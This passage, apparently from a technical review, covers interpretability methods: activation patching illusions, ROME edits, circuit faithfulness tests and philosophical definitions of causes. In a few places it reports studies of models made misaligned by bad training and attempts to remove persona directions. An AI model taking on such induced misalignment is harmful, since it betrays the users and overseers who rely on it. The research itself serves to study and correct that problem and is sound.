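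In a multiple-choice test, a steering vector that shifts a model's preference for an answer letter can also look like one that shifts a personality trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Tan and colleagues, who found similar reversals in Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reversals occurred partly because the models favored particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B".

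### Activating a dormant direction

Patching in values from real prompts can still activate a route the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can happen when the patch is along a direction that combines two parts. One part differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it has the same value on both prompts.

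Take a component with two coordinates, $(h_1, h_2)$, that adds $2h_2$ to the network's output. Its activation is (5, 0) on prompt A and (1, 0) on prompt B. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts, but the output ignores it. The second would change the output, but it is always 0. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \qquad v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B = \tfrac{5}{\sqrt{2}} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = \tfrac{4}{\sqrt{2}}$$

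Multiplying this difference by $v$ gives (2, 2), so the patched activation is (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2).

| What the researcher patches from A into B | Activation | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (5, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction | (3, 2) | 4 |

Only the diagonal patch has any effect. The patched activation has the same coordinate along $v$ as prompt A, so that value is natural, but the activation as a whole is not, because its second coordinate is nonzero and that coordinate is 0 on every prompt.

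In Makelov and colleagues' full example, a third unit carries the signal. The hidden activation for an input $x$ is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the diagonal of the first two units changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching the third unit changes the output by the same amount, so the output alone doesn't show which of the two the network uses.

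Transformers can have many such directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. So at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity, three quarters of the total, have no effect on the layer's output.

### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the direction in GPT-2 small that encodes which of the two names comes first in the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name movers. The researchers searched two places between these groups of heads: the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP and the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

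Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the answer as intended when patched. Success is the percentage by which the patch reduces the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. At 100%, the model on average prefers neither name, and above 100% it prefers the incorrect one.

| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
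|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later computation" means the name movers. The residual stream direction passes both checks, because it still works without the part that the name movers ignore, and patching the whole activation has a similar effect. The MLP direction fails both, because most of its effect disappears without the part that later computation ignores, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer.

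Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Training can't have put a name-position feature into random weights, so finding such a direction is not evidence that the trained MLP has that feature.

### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that useful representations often include parts that later layers ignore, so removing those parts is a bad test.

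Wu, Geiger and colleagues use the third unit of the toy network as their example, since everyone agrees that it carries the signal. The output, $2h_2 + h_3$, does not change if $h_3$ rises by 2 and $h_2$ falls by 1. Removing the component that does not affect the output therefore turns the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched from input 5 into input 1 with this vector, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction looks illusory by that test.

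The counterexample works only because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full output of 5. Wu, Geiger and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does this rescaling, but wrongly expect it to make the shortfall larger. The diagonal direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because a single output can respond to only one direction, here (0, 2, 1). We therefore can't use the toy network to check whether the test separates genuine directions from illusory ones. The experiment on GPT-2 small is better evidence, because the test gave very different results for the two directions in that model.

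Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue that a network can have several correct descriptions. For example, a network that computes $x - x + x$ could be copying its input by either of two routes, one of which the subtraction normally cancels. The toy network fits this description if we redraw the axes so that the diagonal becomes a unit. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but reply that redescribing a transformer in the same way would require mixing the activity of MLPs with that of other components, which do different jobs. They also expect to find such a direction in every MLP that lies between two communicating components, and think it unlikely that all these MLPs contain useful routes that happen to cancel. The result with random weights supports their position.

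The last dispute is about measurement. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, and point out that a patch can halve a very small logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often share a signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

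When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search, 4% of answers changed as intended for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. So the two groups agree on how GPT-2 small does the task and disagree mainly about what to call the MLP direction. "Illusion" seems fair if someone presents the direction as part of the model's normal method, but not if they claim only that patching it shifts the logits.

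### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Changing a network's weights can also open a new route. A method called ROME (Meng and colleagues, 2022) edits a single fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by changing the output weights $W$ of one MLP layer:

$$W' = W + a b^{\top}$$

With the added term, the layer also outputs the vector $a$, scaled by how strongly its hidden activity points along $b$. ROME sets $b$ so that the layer responds to the subject and $a$ so that the model gives the new answer.

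Meng and colleagues used activation patching to find where models store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that ROME also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact being edited.

Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by changing the hidden activity along one direction. They scored each intervention by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, from 0 for no change to 1 for certainty. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's original weights ignore, every score fell below 0.001. This suggests that a ROME edit can use activity that the layer normally ignores to detect the subject and produce the new answer, even if the layer doesn't contain the old fact.

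They also used DAS to find directions that swapped one fact for another. Wu, Geiger and colleagues criticize this experiment because it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction only had to make the model return the other prompt's answer. The criticism is sound, but it doesn't affect the comparison with ROME, which calculates the directions from the edits.

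An edit is supposed to change the network, so working through a new route does not make it a bad edit. But its success does not show that the edited layer had stored the fact.

Conversely, researchers can find a direction in the activations but fail to edit it out of the weights. Nadaf tried three weight edits based on the persona directions, and none removed the misalignment that bad training had caused. In one test, the edited model became misaligned at the same steering strength as the unedited one, and about 97% of the removed structure was present again in its activations. All three edits used the same simple translation from activations to weights, so an edit that targets the weights differently might still work.

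### Controls for added activations

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that a successful intervention establishes the effect of that intervention but does not show that the network has only one mechanism for the behavior. Several controls make it more likely that the added activation uses the normal route.

Researchers can compare the steered value with the values the feature takes on ordinary prompts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues measured steering strength relative to the typical size of a whole activation and limited how many answers could be incoherent. Coherent answers show that the model still works, but they don't show that the feature ever gets that strong without steering. The whole activation also has to be realistic, as the diagonal example shows. Patching the entire component is a useful check because it inserts an activation the component actually produced.

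One control is to add a random vector of the same length as the feature's vector. If it has a similar effect, the behavior may come from general disruption. Random vectors did not have a similar effect in Nadaf's injection experiment, but this test is easy to pass because most random directions have little to do with anything that later layers use. Adding a vector of the same length for an unrelated concept would be a harder test.

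Features from sparse autoencoders need another precaution, because the autoencoder reproduces the activation imperfectly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend adding only the change in the feature:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the feature values before and after the edit, and $D$ converts them into activations. Replacing the whole activation with the autoencoder's version would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the reconstruction error. They also recommend testing an edit that leaves the features unchanged, which should have no effect, and measuring behaviors that the real edit should not alter.

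Researchers can check whether an intervention changes the intermediate steps as a real prompt does. Makelov and colleagues measured what the MLP wrote along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. This output normally differed only slightly between the two name orders, but after the patch it differed strongly and in the opposite direction, so the patch had made the MLP do something new. They also confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to the direction in the residual stream, as the known circuit predicts.

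If the network normally uses a direction to produce a behavior, removing that direction should weaken the behavior unless a backup compensates. Steering with a negative strength differs from removal because it can push the activation past zero and add an opposite signal. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. When they removed the direction instead, misalignment fell.

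Even true removal can be misleading. In the three-unit toy network, removing the diagonal direction changes the hidden activation from $(x, 0, x)$ to $(x/2, -x/2, x)$. The output becomes $2(-x/2) + x$, which is 0 for every input. Patching the diagonal in also changes the output as intended, so the diagonal passes both tests. But setting the first two units to zero leaves the output at $x$, which shows that the network does not need the diagonal to produce it.

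## Which proposed circuits pass both tests?

A circuit passes both tests if it produces the behavior when it runs alone and the network loses the behavior without the circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) turned these requirements into statistical tests, added a test for unnecessary parts, and applied them to six circuits. Two of the circuits came from compiled transformers. The other four came from trained transformers, and none of those four passed all three of the strictest tests.

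### Three strict tests

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on one input at a time. If the two are equivalent, each should do better than the other on about half the inputs. Shi and colleagues allowed that fraction to differ from one half by up to 0.1.

The independence test examines the network that remains after the circuit is removed. If the circuit performs all the relevant computation, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores on the same inputs. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffled the pairs to see how much dependence arises by chance.

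The minimality test removes one connection $e$ from the circuit $C$ and measures the average change in the task score $s$:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\big|$$

Here $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without that connection, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its right answer. To estimate how much a useless connection matters, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of the added connections, repeating this at least 1,000 times. Each connection in the circuit should matter more than 90% of the added connections do. The circuit fails if any of its connections clearly falls short of this threshold.

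One compiled transformer computes the proportion of "x" characters, as in Miller and colleagues' experiments, and the other reverses a sequence. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing "Durs" as "Dursley" when the name has appeared before. The docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function. The last two circuits come from GPT-2 small. One performs IOI, and the other, greater-than, completes "from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

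| Circuit | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" (compiled) | Always equal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversal (compiled) | Always equal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass (disputed) |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

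The compiled circuits are known to be correct, so their results show that a correct circuit can pass. The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections stand out from the random additions.

A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if it is close to the model, because the test counts how often the circuit does worse and ignores by how much. A circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails completely, while one that is much better than the model on half of the inputs and much worse on the other half passes. A circuit passes the independence test whenever the test detects no dependence, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the test misses real dependence.

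### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also ran two looser tests. For sufficiency, they tested whether the proposed circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits built from input-to-output paths. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits containing 30% of the connections.

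A proposed circuit passed the test for partial necessity if removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from outside the proposed circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model.

These standards are low. A random circuit, even a very large one, usually does badly alone because it lacks some connection that the behavior requires. A circuit that passes contains something relevant to the task, but it may also contain many unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, without making either less faithful.

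Under resample ablation, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit had a larger effect than ablating the entire model. This did not happen under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by, particularly under resample ablation.

### Models trained to have small circuits

One way to get circuits that pass both tests is to train a network whose circuits are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

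They wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that switches nodes on or off, and looked for the smallest set of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one channel's reading from or writing to the residual stream. They set nodes outside the circuit to their average value over the general training data. This is a stricter test than averaging over the task's own prompts, because it also removes information that all those prompts share.

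The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with equal loss on the general training data. Gao and colleagues then ablated only the circuit's nodes, leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance fell severely, and slightly more for larger circuits.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark, one indicating that a quotation mark is present and the other its kind. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

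Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the unpruned model works this way, a long enough list should dilute the average and cause errors. Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists on the unpruned model, and it made the predicted mistake. This is better evidence than either ablation score, because the test used the unpruned model and a failure that played no part in finding the circuit.

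### Small circuits that are wrong

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly replicated the difference in circuit size. But the pruning method could also find circuits for behavior that the model does not have. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

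A removal test would expose the nonsense circuit, since the full model has no such behavior to lose, which is a strong reason to run both tests on any circuit found by pruning. Pruning that is free to silence any node can build a mechanism out of parts that do something else in the full network. For example, in one of Drori's circuits for the real task, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although the same head attends mainly to the name in the full model.

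Removal is less likely to expose a circuit that relies on a shortcut for a task the model can do. Drori pruned one model on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either name. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. Many of them relied on the wrong name, so they gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave it 81% on average.

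Two choices in these experiments may have made the circuits look worse. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Drori also let the final normalization step rescale the circuit's output, which amplifies the weak signal from a few nodes. Holding the scale at its normal value made the circuits much larger but improved their performance on same-gender prompts in only one of two models.

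In a smaller check, Drori ablated nodes one at a time and found that every circuit examined contained few of the 20 most damaging ones. Drori suspects that the omitted nodes only keep activations in their usual range, but the result means that a sufficient circuit can omit most of the individually necessary nodes. A commenter on the post suggested ablating random or deliberately unfavorable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them. A circuit that works only when one exact combination of nodes is ablated would then fail.

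### Neurons in an ordinary model

A small circuit can do well on both scores without sparse training. Arora and colleagues found such a circuit, of roughly 200 neurons, for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then scored the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs.

Neurons needed larger circuits than sparse autoencoder features when ranked with integrated gradients, an older way of estimating each neuron's effect, but not when ranked with relevance patching. A proposed circuit can therefore fail either test because of a poor ranking, even if the network contains a small circuit that would pass.

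The good scores also depend on how little the test removes. Only MLP neurons could be excluded from the circuit, so all the attention heads kept running. Ablation replaced each excluded neuron's value with its average over similar sentences, which preserves whatever those sentences have in common. The 200 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural, but they rely heavily on the rest of the model and are not a complete mechanism for producing a verb.

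### A circuit that works where it shouldn't

*Retrieval and competition* examines ESM2-8M, a six-layer protein model. Nearly all proteins begin with the amino acid methionine. When the researchers hid the first amino acid of a sequence, the model's top prediction was methionine for 57 of 63 test sequences, including random ones.

To find a minimal circuit, the researchers zeroed the least important part, then the next, until the prediction failed. When they zeroed parts only at the hidden position, two attention heads were enough. Alone, the heads predicted methionine for 50% and 5% of sequences, but together they predicted it for 100%. When the researchers zeroed parts at every position, the two heads were no longer enough, and the most common minimal set was three early MLP layers and the attention of the last layer. The MLPs prepare the token that marks the beginning of the sequence, a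 step the first test had left intact, and the last layer retrieves the methionine signal from that token.

The last part of this circuit is also necessary. Zeroing the last layer's attention at the hidden position stopped the methionine prediction in 91% of sequences, while zeroing any other layer's attention or MLP did not cause widespread failure.

The two tests agree on these prompts. But when the hidden amino acid was inside the sequence, the full model never predicted methionine, whereas the isolated circuit did so 41% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to other circuits, which normally outweigh the methionine signal at internal positions. Zeroing so much of the network may also have pushed the remaining parts into unusual states, so the loss of those circuits may not explain all of the 41%.

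Competing components also override the methionine circuit at the first position. When a sequence repeats a single amino acid, the model predicts that amino acid instead of methionine. The researchers patched the main methionine head's output from ordinary sequences into six such sequences, but this did not restore the methionine prediction in any of them. The circuit is therefore sufficient in isolation, but its main head is not sufficient to restore the prediction while the competing components are active.

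### Populations of heads

Some behaviors have no small circuit at the level of attention heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes how Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, classifies a sentence after seeing labeled examples. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to infer from the prompt that, for example, "foo" goes with pleasant sentences. The researchers measured success by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

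The experiment replaced the outputs of all heads outside a chosen set, but only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. The model processed the examples earlier in the prompt normally. The table shows the results when the replacement outputs came from other prompts with the same pair of labels.

| Heads kept | Margin, symbol labels ("foo") | Margin, rare-word labels ("quil") |
|---|---|---|
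| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 in the circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 in the larger circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set, same size as the larger circuit | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The paper says that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label, but the figures work out to 49% and 59%. On symbol labels, the 189 heads have a margin of 1.44, which is 0.89 higher than the intact model's. They do better than the model because many of the heads left out are what the paper calls brakes, which work against the most recently seen label.

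The researchers call the larger circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It contains enough to produce the behavior, but it is a less accurate description of the model because it more than doubles the model's margin. The smaller circuit produces only about half the margin. In Llama-3.2-3B, the corresponding circuit exceeded the model by only 0.03 on symbol labels but by 0.75 on rare words.

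Without the random sets, the test could have been badly misleading. When the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages over ordinary text, an earlier circuit of 67 heads had a margin of about −0.8, but so did a random set of 67 heads and the network with no heads kept. This replacement disturbed the network so much that no set of heads could have passed.

In the removal test, the researchers ablated groups of heads with a known role instead of the whole circuit. Removing 20 "reader" heads, which find the examples that match the new sentence, lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing 24 "brake" heads raised it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Removing any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14, so testing heads one at a time would have suggested that hardly any were needed.

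### What the passing circuits have in common

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports that a circuit for living and non-living things, made up of 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B, restored 85% of the difference between matched prompts. Three other models needed between 7% and 13% of their connections. Random sets of the same size restored almost none of the difference.

| Model | Behavior | Circuit size | Kept alone | Removed | Baseline |
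|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Closing a string | 12 nodes, 9 connections | Nearly perfect | Severe loss, as on the other tasks | Circuits in dense models about 16 times larger on average |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Subject-verb agreement | About 200 MLP neurons | Faithfulness near 1 | Completeness near 0 (the ideal) | All MLP neurons ablated |
| ESM2-8M | Methionine at the start of a protein | 3 MLP layers and 1 attention layer | 100% at the start, 41% elsewhere | Removing the attention layer stops 91% of predictions | Full model: 100% at the start, 0% elsewhere |
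| Qwen3-4B | Learning labels from examples | 79 heads | 49% and 59% of the margin | 20 readers: margin falls by 0.74 | 20 random heads: margin rises by 0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | Learning labels from examples | 189 heads | 2.6 and 2.1 times the margin | Tested by group, as above | Random heads kept: margins of −0.09 and 0.16 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Living or non-living noun | 1.74% of connections | 85% of the difference restored | Top 20 connections: faithfulness below 0.1 | Random connections: almost nothing restored |

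The circuit sizes in this table are not comparable, because the tests disable different amounts of the network. A circuit passes more easily, and can be smaller, when the test leaves more of the network running. The test of the neuron circuit leaves all of the attention heads running, and the tests of the in-context learning circuits leave all of the earlier positions intact. The protein model's two-head circuit stopped working once the researchers extended the ablation to every position.

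Sparse training makes circuits smaller, but a circuit can pass both tests without it, as the 200 neurons in Llama did. It also doesn't guarantee a correct circuit, since Drori's circuits went wrong even with sparse training. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

Narrow tasks seem to need smaller circuits. The smallest circuits that do well on both tests all handle a choice between two tokens in sentences or code built from a template. Sorting nouns by whether they are alive, or learning a new label from examples, took far more of the network. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also used different models, components and search methods. In the noun-sorting task, changing only the model can change the circuit's size several-fold.

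When the two tests disagree, removing the circuit usually breaks the behavior, but the circuit is too small to produce the behavior alone. Removing a few connections can break a computation that needs hundreds, as the animacy circuits illustrate. To pass both tests, researchers have to add connections until the circuit works alone, and each added connection may contribute very little.

A circuit that agrees with the model on the prompts used to find it may still behave differently on others. Finding the methionine circuit's errors required testing it at positions where the model does not predict methionine, and finding those of Drori's pronoun circuits required sentences with two names of the same gender. Keeping or removing the circuits on the original prompts would not have revealed these errors, because the circuits gave the right answers on those prompts.

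## Should a feature be defined by sufficiency, necessity or both?

A feature is supposed to do an identifiable job in the network, and the tests so far show what happens when someone removes or inserts it. To define features by these tests, we have to decide which results qualify a component as a feature. We could require it to be necessary, sufficient, both, or at least one of the two. Each of these four rules gives a wrong answer on some small network. A fifth rule, which philosophers and lawyers developed for causes in general, does better.

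The table applies all five rules to component A in three networks from earlier sections. Every component is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. "Sufficient" here means sufficient to restore the behavior.

| Network | Necessary | Sufficient | Both | Either | Needed member of some sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A AND B | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
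| (A OR A′) AND B | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Four simple definitions

In 1748, David Hume defined a cause as something necessary for its effect, and David Lewis made the definition precise in 1973, according to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024). This definition suits neural networks because the test starts from a normal run. If removing a component's information breaks the behavior, the network was relying on that component. But the definition excludes A from the OR network, and it would exclude the name movers in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit because they have backups.

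Mueller gives the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have shattered it, so neither throw was necessary, and if a cause must be necessary, neither child broke the bottle. Mueller expects such cases to be more common in neural networks than in everyday life, because a layer has many neurons and some of them probably have similar effects. But Mueller concedes that the effects of several components usually add up, so each still makes a measurable difference. The vision-language heads described earlier fit this pattern.

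A definition by sufficiency counts both rocks, and it picks out the components that someone could use to produce the behavior. But it excludes A in the AND network, even though the network can't work without A. It also admits directions that act only through a route the network doesn't normally use.

Requiring both removes some of these errors, although the diagonal direction in the earlier three-unit network passed both tests without being needed. The larger problem is that this rule excludes a lot. In the IOI circuit, it would leave out the name movers, which are not necessary, and most of the heads that detect the repeated name, which are not sufficient. Neuroscientists have had a similar problem with command neurons, single neurons said to trigger a whole behavior. The blogger Neurocritic (2018), in *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, reports a count of only three that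 meet both criteria, one each in a lobster, a sea slug and a fruit fly.

Mueller recommends counting a component if ablating it harms the behavior or if injecting it produces the behavior. Using both tests can identify components that one test alone would miss. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives an example from memory research. Several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories. A researcher who relied on them might never have discovered that it can be sufficient for retrieval.

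This is good advice for a search but a weak definition, because a false positive on either test admits a component. It also misses A in the third network. Ablating A changes nothing because A′ takes its place, and restoring A alone changes nothing because B is still off.

### The dispute over the phrase in biology

Biologists have long described genes and neurons as "necessary and sufficient" for a process. In 2018 Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara objected that this misuses a term from logic. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for being a square, because every square has these properties and every polygon with them is a square. No gene is equivalent to a biological process in this way. The Yoshiharas proposed saying "indispensable" and "inducing" instead.

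Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defend the phrase as geneticists' shorthand for the results of two experiments. Disabling a gene stops a process, and activating the gene makes the process happen to excess, or at a time or place where it normally wouldn't. They stress that geneticists are reporting results, not defining the gene. This is a good defense of the phrase, but it doesn't support using the two tests as a definition.

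Anderson and Sternberg accept that the phrase "necessary and sufficient" is ambiguous for groups of neurons. Activating a group may trigger a behavior through some of its members, while inhibiting the group may block the behavior through others. Likewise, a circuit in a neural network can pass both tests as a whole even if no single component passes both.

Sufficiency tests can separate permissive factors from instructive ones. Gasoline is permissive because a car needs it to run but doesn't go faster on a full tank than on a half-full one. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder increases the speed. Removing either one stops the car, so a researcher has to increase each of them to tell the difference. Similarly, a component that only keeps activations in their usual range would be necessary for many tasks without carrying information about any of them.

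In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, an essay for the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay argues that sufficiency always depends on the state of the rest of the system. A structure in the brainstem can't produce a mouse's cry without working lungs and vocal cords, and activating the same neurons may have a different effect if the circuits they feed into are in a different state. One solution is to include those conditions in the definition.

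### A needed part of a sufficient set

In *Causes and Conditions*, J. L. Mackie (1965) used both necessity and sufficiency to define causes in general. Suppose experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. But these conditions were sufficient together, and the others would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

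In symbols, the effect $P$ occurs exactly when

$$(A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y$$

where $A$ is the short circuit, $X$ is the other conditions it needed, and $Y$ covers every other way for the fire to start. $A$ is an INUS condition if neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient alone. Mackie says that $A$ is "at least" an INUS condition if it fits a simpler version of the formula, with $X$ or $Y$ missing. This wider category includes A in all three networks. In the OR network A needs no $X$, and in the AND network there is no $Y$. In the third network $X$ is B, and $Y$ is A′ together with B.

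Law has a similar idea in the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act, which is a test of necessity. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, argue that the usual test is inadequate and defend NESS. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Richard Wright proposed NESS in 1985, building on Mackie and on a largely identical test by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under NESS, both children broke the bottle, because each throw is a necessary part of its own sufficient set, which also includes facts such as the bottle's fragility.

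Mackie's full account of "A caused P" is stricter. It requires that $A$ and $X$ were present and that every sufficient combination without $A$ was absent. If two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same time, neither bullet meets the second requirement. Mackie accepts this result because people hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death. The NESS version seems better for neural networks, because under Mackie's account neither input of an OR gate would count as contributing to the output when both are on.

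Mackie also treats causes as relative to a "causal field", the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. A man's exposure to radiation may explain why he developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but it can't explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Interpretability researchers choose a field whenever they choose prompts and decide which components to leave running. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running when they tested the IOI circuit, so the MLPs were part of the field and could not appear in the circuit.

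This definition's main weakness is that components can meet it too easily. A component qualifies if it belongs to even one sufficient set, so excluding it requires ruling out every such set. In the XOR network, where the sufficient sets have no member in common, five of the six nodes qualify, including four that cancel out whenever the full network runs. GPT-2 has many nearly separate IOI circuits, so a large part of the model might qualify too.

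### Backups that act only after damage

A backup that stays inactive until another component fails is a case of what philosophers call preemption. Mackie's example is a crime committed by two gang members, Smith and Jones. If they had not done it, their boss would have sent others. Let $A$ be their action, $X$ the circumstances that let them succeed, and $Z$ the circumstances that would have let the others succeed. The crime happens if

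$$(A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } (\text{not } A \text{ and } Z)$$

Both $X$ and $Z$ held. Mackie argues that $A$ was the cause because "$A$ and $X$" was the only combination fully present. The other combination requires $A$ to be absent.

Mackie's definition does not give this intuitive verdict. If $X$ and $Z$ both hold, the crime happens whatever Smith and Jones do, so "$X$ and $Z$" is a third sufficient combination. Neither half is sufficient alone, and the combination was present and does not include $A$. By Mackie's last requirement, Smith and Jones did not cause the crime. The NESS version avoids this problem because it doesn't require other sufficient sets to be absent.

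NESS has a different problem when researchers apply it to network components. Suppose a signal S switches on a main component N. A backup K switches on only if S is on and N is off, and the output is N OR K.

| Run | S | N | K | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| K ablated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N and K ablated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S can produce the output with either N or K, so each of those two is a needed member of a sufficient set. But K did nothing in the normal run and became active only because the test ablated N.

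Researchers can tell N from K by holding each at its normal value while ablating everything else. The output is 1 when N is held at 1, and 0 when K is held at 0. A definition of what a component did on a particular prompt should therefore require that its actual activation was a necessary part of a sufficient set. A definition of what the component can do may use the looser version, which includes K.

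Mueller describes backup heads as a case of preemption and says that simple ablation would find the first cause but miss the backup. But when the backup is complete, as K is, ablating one component at a time finds neither. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a mixed case, since they are partly active in the normal run.

### Effects on other components

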